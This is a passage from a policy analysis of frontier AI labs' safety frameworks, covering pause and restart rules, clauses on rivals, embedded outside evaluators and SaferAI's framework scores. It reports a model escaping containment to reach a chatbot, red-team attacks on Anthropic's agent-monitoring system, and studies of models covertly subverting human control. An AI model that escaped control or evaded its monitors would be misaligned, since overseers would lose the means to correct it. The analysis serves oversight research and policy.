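The framework should also set conditions for resuming work. The developer should have found what went wrong, fixed it, and had people try hard to defeat the fix. It should also have a new safety case for the work it wants to restart, approved by someone who is not responsible for the schedule. OpenAI's August restart met part of this standard. The company reviewed its suspended work item by item and resumed the large run only once new security requirements were in place. But it wrote many of those requirements during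 the pause, when every day of delay was costly, and outsiders could not check how demanding they were. The model that reached the chatbot got out about three weeks after the restart. Nothing published links it to the restarted run, but the new requirements did not stop it from getting out, so they were not yet strict enough.

### Should the promise hold if rivals do not stop?

These pauses lasted days or weeks, and the delay to Anthropic's next training run lasted six weeks. A company can absorb delays that short, but one that paused for a year could lose its place at the frontier. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written policies that account for that risk.

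OpenAI's provision dates from April 2025 and drew criticism immediately, according to Fortune (2025). If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was revising the framework, so this wording may change (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

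Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy ended what the company had called a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment had applied regardless of what rivals did. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

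In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" to have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If there is strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

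| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Full requirements apply | Promises to delay as needed while its lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong protections | Full requirements apply | Promises to delay until it matches them |
| A close rival has weak protections | May loosen its requirements once the rival releases a model | Makes no promise to delay |

The bottom row describes the situation where a promise to stop would require the greatest sacrifice, and it may also be the most likely. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, and it remains free to do so. Its two promises apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, which is no longer far off, given the company's November filing. For weapons risks, it commits instead to keeping protections at least as strong as its present ones.

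The policies also have opposite defaults. OpenAI's requirements stand unless it can show that a rival has undercut them. Anthropic's promises take effect only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its rivals are safe. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so in doubtful cases only OpenAI stays bound. But if the risks posed by other companies play a major part in Anthropic's decision to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report, and the company must explain how it compares with its competitors.

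The case for such clauses is that one company's restraint may not reduce the total danger. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and one stops 95% of attackers while the other stops 50%. If 100 attackers divide evenly between them, 27 or 28 will succeed. If the more careful company withdraws and its 50 attackers switch to the other model, 50 will succeed. Anthropic adds that a developer that stops alone also loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier, while the least careful companies set the pace. In June 2026 it argued that a pause by one company would mostly let whoever continued take the lead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

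Rivals' weaker safeguards can justify relaxing a company's own safeguards against misuse, because attackers can choose whichever model is easiest to abuse. They do not justify relaxing safeguards against a model that might escape or sabotage its developer, because one company's carelessness does not make another's model safer. If two companies each run a 1% chance a year of losing control of a model, the combined risk is about 2%, and either company can halve it by stopping. It is therefore defensible for a framework to let a company respond to rivals by relaxing filters on information already available elsewhere, but not by relaxing containment.

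If every company has such a clause, each may continue because the others are, even if all of them would prefer to stop together. The clauses would also allow them all to stop, but one company has to stop first or prove that it will. Leading companies also influence the pace they say they cannot control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That statement is stronger than anything in the company's policy on close races, but it has no threshold that an outsider could check.

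A firm promise may also change what rivals do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the original policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. He regards the new version as "basically giving up on hard commitments". His example shows that companies will copy a document, which costs little, but nobody yet knows whether they would copy a long and expensive halt. A company that has already withdrawn a firm promise will find it harder to persuade competitors that it would keep the next one.

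A better framework would retain the promise to stop but limit the exception. The exception should cover only safeguards against misuse, and only where an outside body confirms that attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model. It should expire when the rival improves its protections. The promise should hold for safeguards on containment and against theft, whatever other developers do.

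Companies could also pause together. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a set of evaluations pauses certain work, and other developers are notified and pause related work too. They resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds. The simplest version relies on public pressure, while others use an agreement among developers or a single auditor who tests all their models. A shared auditor would give each company a way to know whether the others have stopped, which the present clauses don't provide.

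## Who should check that developers keep to their frameworks?

OpenAI wrote many of the conditions for restarting its largest training run, and Anthropic decided for itself that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold. Both companies may have judged well, but they benefit from going ahead, and outsiders had little means of checking their decisions. A checker must be independent enough to report problems, have the access and expertise to find them, and work fast enough to report them before the developer moves on to its next model. Someone must also have the power to make a developer cooperate if it refuses.

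The ratings below are rough, and those for arrangements that nobody has yet tried on frontier AI are partly guesses.

| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Expertise | Speed | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal teams and board committees | Weak: the company employs or appoints them | Complete | Strong in the teams, uneven on boards | Minutes to days | A board can overrule managers |
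| Hired auditors | Weak: the developer chooses and pays them | Whatever the contract allows | Varies | Weeks to months | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Moderate: the developer still has to invite them | Close to an employee's, at best | Strong, but in short supply | Days to weeks | None, though they can publish |
| Private verification bodies under public supervision | Depends on who assigns and pays them | Whatever the law requires | Potentially strong | Weeks | Through the public supervisor |
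| Government examiners or a licensing authority | Strong against companies, weaker against politicians | Whatever the law requires | Hard to recruit | Slow unless the law sets deadlines | Fines, or a block on release |

### Company staff and hired auditors

Only a company's own staff can see everything and stop a training run within minutes. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The committee's directors can overrule managers but rely on them for most of their information.

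Outsiders have found weaknesses that internal teams missed. In work published in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Later in the year, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes much more serious claims about OpenAI in a lawsuit filed in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says he alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI, and that the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety.

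A hired auditor brings a fresh view but has a reason to please its client. Anthropic says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture is hard to reconcile with that standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each partner expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. It may do the testing very well, but a public that doubts Anthropic has little reason to treat Accenture's approval as separate evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

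METR comes closer to passing the test. It is funded by donations, with about $71 million committed in the six months to August 2026, and accepts no payment for its evaluations. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give METR access to their models and free usage, some of which it uses for its own research. METR cannot do its work without that access, so it too has something to lose from offending the companies.

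### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Embedded evaluation is meant to give outsiders the knowledge that a developer's own staff have. Amodei promised it for Anthropic on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day. Both companies have also signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to use outside evaluators.

Earlier outside reviews had been brief or narrow. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days in all at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that they had so much material that they left much of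 the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

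METR's publication rights are fairly strong. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

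This falls somewhat short of an employee's access, since many Anthropic researchers must know how the models are built. The gap probably matters little for most questions about safety practice. The size of the team matters more. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Six people can still investigate a few questions thoroughly, so METR should say which questions it did not investigate. It has promised to describe the limits of its work.

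In a separate study, METR measured how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to avoid speeding up other developers. That is a serious argument, but a company with something to hide would make it too. An outside referee who could see the redacted passages would be better placed than Anthropic to decide what should be redacted.

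### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November, and calls it a first phase (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves in advance which staff they may talk to |
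| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no publishing of results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects are useful. Apollo Research, for example, will examine training data, evaluations and records of internal use to see whether a model has worked covertly against its developer. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of this work in public as an essential condition. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions under which its staff will work.

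Still, these arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before talking substantively with that employee, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

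A more basic omission, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's slow response to the alarm in September shows why someone should. An evaluator trying to find out what caused the delay would want to interview the staff in private and read their messages from that day, but the pilots make both difficult.

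Giving evaluators deeper access does create security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, in one case trying to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near misses. An evaluator that held unreleased models or detailed training secrets would attract stronger attackers. This is a good reason for developers to make evaluators work on company premises and equipment, as they do at Anthropic, but not a good reason for developers to choose whom evaluators may interview.

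### Ball's case for private verification

Even the best embedded evaluators need the company's permission to work there, and a company under pressure can withdraw it. Dean Ball, who helped draft America's AI Action Plan while working in the White House, wants to make outside checks routine without giving the government control of releases. He made the case in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* in April 2026, soon after Anthropic had held back its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities.

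Ball thinks a licensing body like the US Food and Drug Administration would fail because a general-purpose technology creates too many kinds of risk for one agency to understand. The agency would face pressure from both the industry and groups opposed to AI. He also rejects nationalisation, because a government project might be unable to employ the foreign researchers who make up as much as half of the research staff at leading companies, and because taxpayers would have to fund the data centres.

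But he doesn't want to leave the companies alone either. He accepts that light regulation helped the United States succeed in computers, software and the internet, but says that "AI really is different". He would start with national transparency rules for the gravest risks and money for government testing of threats to national security. Private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute would then inspect the largest developers, much as auditors do, to check whether the developers' claims about safeguards are true. These organisations would also answer questions from federal officials.

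This plan gives the work to people who already have the expertise, and several competing verifiers are harder to capture than one agency. However, Ball does not say who would pay the verifiers or what would happen to a developer that failed an inspection.

If developers choose and pay their verifiers, strict verifiers will lose business to lenient ones, and competition between verifiers will worsen the problem. The obvious remedy is to charge developers a fee, pool the money and let a public body assign the verifiers. Anthropic moved in this direction in June 2026 when it proposed funding mechanisms that keep evaluators free of conflicts of interest, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. It also proposed penalties that are tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. But Anthropic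 and OpenAI still pick their own evaluators.

An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for one to exist. Companies rarely make claims about this risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A verifier can therefore confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, encrypted its weights or paused when its rules required it to, but cannot yet certify that a model is safe. Cotra concludes that companies should publish the underlying evidence so that researchers can debate it and develop standards.

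### Federal examiners and a common hazard scale

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. But METR lacks the examiners' authority. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and the regulator they work for can impose penalties.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would place federal examiners inside AI companies and rate models on a common hazard scale, modelled on nuclear and biosafety levels. Each developer now uses its own labels, such as OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's "CB-2", so an outsider cannot easily tell which of two companies has the more dangerous model or the weaker protection. With a shared scale, examiners could apply the same requirements to both companies.

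Biosafety levels are a good precedent in one respect, because they specify what containment a laboratory needs before work begins. But an AI model's hazard can grow after its release, while a microbe's is fairly stable, so examiners would have to rate models repeatedly, using the same weak tests that developers use. A company might also work to keep its model just below the next level. A similar scale for AI would make disagreements easier to see without settling them.

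The proposal would also make companies liable for concealing risks in AI built for defence. Secrecy is often legitimate in defence work, which limits what public reports and outside researchers can expose and makes a legal penalty more important. But penalising only concealment could discourage companies from looking for risks, so the penalty should come with a duty to test.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed combining public and private checks in October. Under her plan, a federal standards agency would write the rules, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance before a developer released a model. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* adds that developers would have to give qualified testers the access they needed.

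Events in 2026 showed that political capture is a real danger. In June an executive order called for a framework giving the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, and the White House then decided to keep that framework secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review such models. She objects that the process had no published criteria or fixed timetable, in a period when the government shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. When officials have that much discretion, a company's treatment may depend on its relations with them. She considers export controls a better precedent, because the government has for decades published technical thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

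A column in Semafor's *View* is less critical of the secrecy. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the reviews mainly give the government advance notice of new hacking abilities, which officials would want to keep private. That may justify hiding the test questions, but not hiding what triggers a review, how long it lasts or how a company can appeal.

Given these weaknesses, private verifiers and embedded evaluators should do most of the technical work, since they have the staff for it. A public agency should assign them, guarantee their access and keep enough experts of its own to judge their reports. The agency should be able to stop a release or a training run, but only at the highest hazard levels and under published criteria and deadlines. Ball's objection to licensing is strong against an agency that must approve every use of AI, but much weaker against one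 that can intervene only in a handful of the most dangerous models.

### Incident reports, whistleblowers and liability

Inspectors cannot observe everything developers do, so they rely on others to report problems. Anthropic's June proposal would have developers report major safety incidents to the authorities within 15 days, and existing laws set their own deadlines. Cantwell's plan covers failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over AI agents, and a bill called the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress after a serious report. A reporting rule should include near misses, because a model that escapes its test environment reveals the same flaw whether or not it does damage. Some incidents will also matter abroad, and Amodei has welcomed White House steps to set up an incident hotline with China.

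A company can decide not to report an incident, or persuade itself that the incident was minor, and then only its employees know about it. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that developers should adopt much stronger whistleblower protections so that the public can trust them to follow their own policies on unreleased models. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and breaking a voluntary framework may not be illegal. Protection should therefore also cover people who report that a company has broken its published safety commitments.

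OpenAI's recent conduct has made this more urgent. The company fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside work on safety. All three have since said that the terms of the new pilots make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They have reason to resent the company, and the dismissals may have been justified. Even so, an employee who saw them leave, and who knows that Apollo's team must tell OpenAI if staff contact it without approval, will probably keep quiet. Letting evaluators interview staff in private, as METR proposes, would help, as would a confidential line to a public agency.

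Publication lets outsiders catch what the inspectors missed. Evaluators should be able to publish on a fixed timetable, say whether they disagree with the company, and state how any redactions affect their conclusions. These rights work best with companies that care about their reputation. Mowshowitz doubts that any reporting requirement would be hard for a company such as xAI or Meta to game if it wanted to. This is the main reason to back publication with penalties.

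Courts can add pressure after harm has occurred. Amodei holds that a company that complies with AI legislation should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. Written rules will always lag behind the newest models, and a developer often learns of a danger before any regulator does. If compliance were a complete defence, the developer could ignore that danger without being liable. Companies may reasonably object that they need to know what the law requires of them, and courts could partly address this by treating compliance as evidence of care, but not as proof.

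Liability cannot replace inspection, as Amodei also says. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the possible harm is catastrophic enough to exceed the company's value.

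## How good are the frameworks that companies have written?

Inspectors can hold a developer only to what it has promised, so the wording of companies' frameworks matters a great deal. METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

| Element | Companies that include it | Companies that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
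| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

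Six companies include all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, includes four.

METR records whether a framework includes an element, not how firmly the company commits to it. Under accountability, for example, METR counts a company that intends to explore outside oversight the same as one that promises an annual audit.

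### Twelve companies and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores how firm and detailed each commitment is. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, wrote the paper. They took 65 criteria from the scheme of Campos and colleagues. The scheme's four areas (identification, analysis, treatment and governance) each count for a quarter of the total score.

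A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). On risk tolerance, for example, Meta received 75% for describing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams. Google DeepMind received 10% because its framework refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

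| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
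| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median total is 18%. Small differences in rank mean little because they depend on the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI only because of governance. Averaged over the other three areas, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. The researchers also had some stake in the outcome. Three of them, Siméon Campos, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, had helped write the scheme behind the criteria, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. SaferAI discloses its work for G42 and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

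The low scores across the whole industry are harder to dismiss, and three weaknesses recur. The first is that companies prepare mainly for dangers already on their lists. All twelve scored 10% or less for committing to search for unknown kinds of risk through open-ended testing. Meta is a partial exception because it plans periodic workshops and threat-modelling exercises that could add new dangers later.

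Companies also leave their risk tolerance vague. None states it as a probability combined with a severity, and none scored above 22% on this part of the assessment. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's threshold is at least ten times higher in lives and a hundred times higher in money.

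The frameworks are weakest at protecting against a model that escapes its developer's control. SaferAI scored them on whether they had ways to show that such a model is safe even if filters and containment fail, and the median score was 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%. Its framework lists conditions that would be reassuring, such as a model being unable to carry out tasks on its own, but gives no measurable test for them.

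### Is aviation a fair standard?

Airlines and nuclear operators learned many of the practices behind SaferAI's standard from accidents, but AI developers must prepare for some disasters that nobody could learn from afterwards.

They also lack good measurements. Cotra points out that when a company reports that its model did well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training only taught the model to do well on those tests. A developer would gain points in SaferAI's scheme by writing down a numerical tolerance for loss of control, but it would know no more about its model unless it could also explain where the number came from.

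The comparison is much fairer for governance, because a company can appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit team without any new science. Yet eight of the twelve companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

SaferAI found the same difference between the two areas. It calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. For example, G42 promises annual outside audits, NVIDIA promises regular safety drills, and Anthropic promises its staff a way to report breaches of its policy anonymously. A company that combined all the best provisions would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysis, and 54% overall, which is three times the median. That is a more reasonable target for now than 100%, because at least one of the twelve has already made each commitment.

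The immaturity of the science explains the low scores on analysis, but it does not make the models safer. An aviation regulator would not accept the lack of a test method as a reason to certify an aircraft.

Even a high score from SaferAI would be weak evidence that a framework is sound, because SaferAI checks whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well on capability thresholds while setting them too high to catch a dangerous model, or promise outside audits and then hire unqualified auditors.

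### The three leading frameworks now

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten it, and version 3.4 is now in force. The rewrite would probably lower Anthropic's score, because the company specifies less about its tests and safeguards in advance and has narrowed its promise to stop. (The old promise had an exception too. Under version 2.2, Anthropic might have lowered its required safeguards if a rival had developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection.) Regular risk reports should offset some of that loss. Mowshowitz thinks the parts most likely to matter are the reports, the safety roadmap, and the power of senior executives and the board to veto major advances. But he calls the whole policy, including those parts, "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

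The table compares that policy with the versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks in METR's December 2025 survey. OpenAI has been revising its framework since August 2026.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; misalignment, through its risk reports | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
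| Thresholds | Help to people with basic technical training; replacement of rare weapons experts; automation of research or a doubled pace of progress | "High" and "Critical" levels | Mostly a single "Critical Capability Level" for each danger |
| Evaluation timing | A risk report every three to six months | Before release, and during development for the Critical level | A provision on when to test models, but no schedule for retesting safeguards |
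| Outside review | Aims for public outside review of risk reports, but does not always require it | Outside checks of security; outside tests of safeguards if OpenAI considers them necessary | Optional and advisory |

Google DeepMind's framework covers the widest range of dangers but commits the company to the least. It describes its thresholds for misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) as exploratory, and sets no acceptable level of risk for them. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is unusually precise. A model can reach it by helping to produce a new generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, if that pace is sustained for several months. An outsider with the right data could check whether a model had met this threshold, which is rarely possible when a threshold depends on words like "meaningful" or "severe".

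SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Anthropic did give its reasons when it changed its policy in February 2026. But it has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticises for having no binding provisions on the models Anthropic uses internally. Amodei defends both documents as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

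### xAI and the Chinese developers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is strong on describing danger and weak on preventing it. Its framework breaks down in five steps how someone could use a model to make a biological or chemical weapon, which SaferAI considers the best published example. On treatment, however, xAI scored 5%, the lowest of the twelve. About protecting its model weights, it says little more than that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards".

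xAI's draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which it had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. There is no evidence that xAI removed them for that reason, but the change meant that outsiders could no longer hold Grok 4 to the standard it had failed.

xAI also shows how much such assessments depend on interpretation. The company says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is serious enough. SaferAI gave its halting policy 50%, level with OpenAI and Anthropic, while METR does not count xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development. METR's reading seems better, because a company that only says it "may" stop has not committed to anything.

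The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, uses 33 indicators in six areas and covers safety practices beyond what companies write in their frameworks. It ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead. A company that does more than it promises will do better in the index than in SaferAI's ratings, which reward written promises that outsiders can hold the company to.

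SaferAI could not score five leading Chinese developers because they had not published frameworks by the time of its study. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI had signed the Seoul commitments, but Alibaba and DeepSeek had not. Those two may test their models privately, but outsiders have no promise to compare their conduct with. This is a particular problem for developers that let anyone download their model weights, as Alibaba and DeepSeek often do, because they cannot add a filter or withdraw the model afterwards.

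### Do companies do what they wrote?

By December 2025, only 60% of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the frameworks they promised, and those that had did not always follow them. xAI, for example, committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

Anthropic has had a more serious lapse. In May 2025 it began using classifiers that stop its most capable models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms. Outside vendors had vetted them, which made misuse less likely than among the general public,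 but a large channel still lacked a safeguard that Anthropic had presented as a condition of deployment. Outsiders learned of the gap from Anthropic's August risk report. Someone who had read only the framework would have assumed that the filters were on.

Companies sometimes do more than they promised. Amodei points out that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking. He thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. He also says Anthropic's biological filters block so much legitimate work that competitors advertise their own as more permissive. Amodei was defending his company, but the delay did happen, and it set the company back. It shows that the people in charge were willing to wait on that occasion, but not whether they or their successors would do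 so again.

It is harder to judge whether a company's protections are adequate than whether they exist. Anthropic has the longest public record of outside reviews, because METR has reviewed its risk reports repeatedly. In the first review, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was low. In March 2026, METR (2026) found weaknesses in the reasoning of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion.

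Anthropic had a harder case to make in its August report. It based its argument about misalignment on eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning things they could do without being caught. Others are that severe misalignment across a model's whole behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's protections would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

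In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

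The review has its own limits. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that METR's embedded team later received, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the changes it prompted did not alter the reviewers' conclusions. Such a veto was normal for the industry, since none of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study had promised to let outsiders publish their findings without interference. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to be published.

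If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will not stay low as the models improve. Keeping it low would then depend more on safeguards and alignment training, the parts of Anthropic's case that Jurkovic and colleagues found least convincing. They agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the models that existed in July. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and would need new evidence to apply that conclusion to it.

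## What do the laws of the European Union, California and New York require?

xAI was not legally required to explain why it removed the capability thresholds from its framework in August 2025. California law would now require the company to publish its reasons within 30 days, and the state could seek a penalty if xAI then violated the revised framework. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's. The European Union goes further by setting standards for what a framework contains.

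### The European Union

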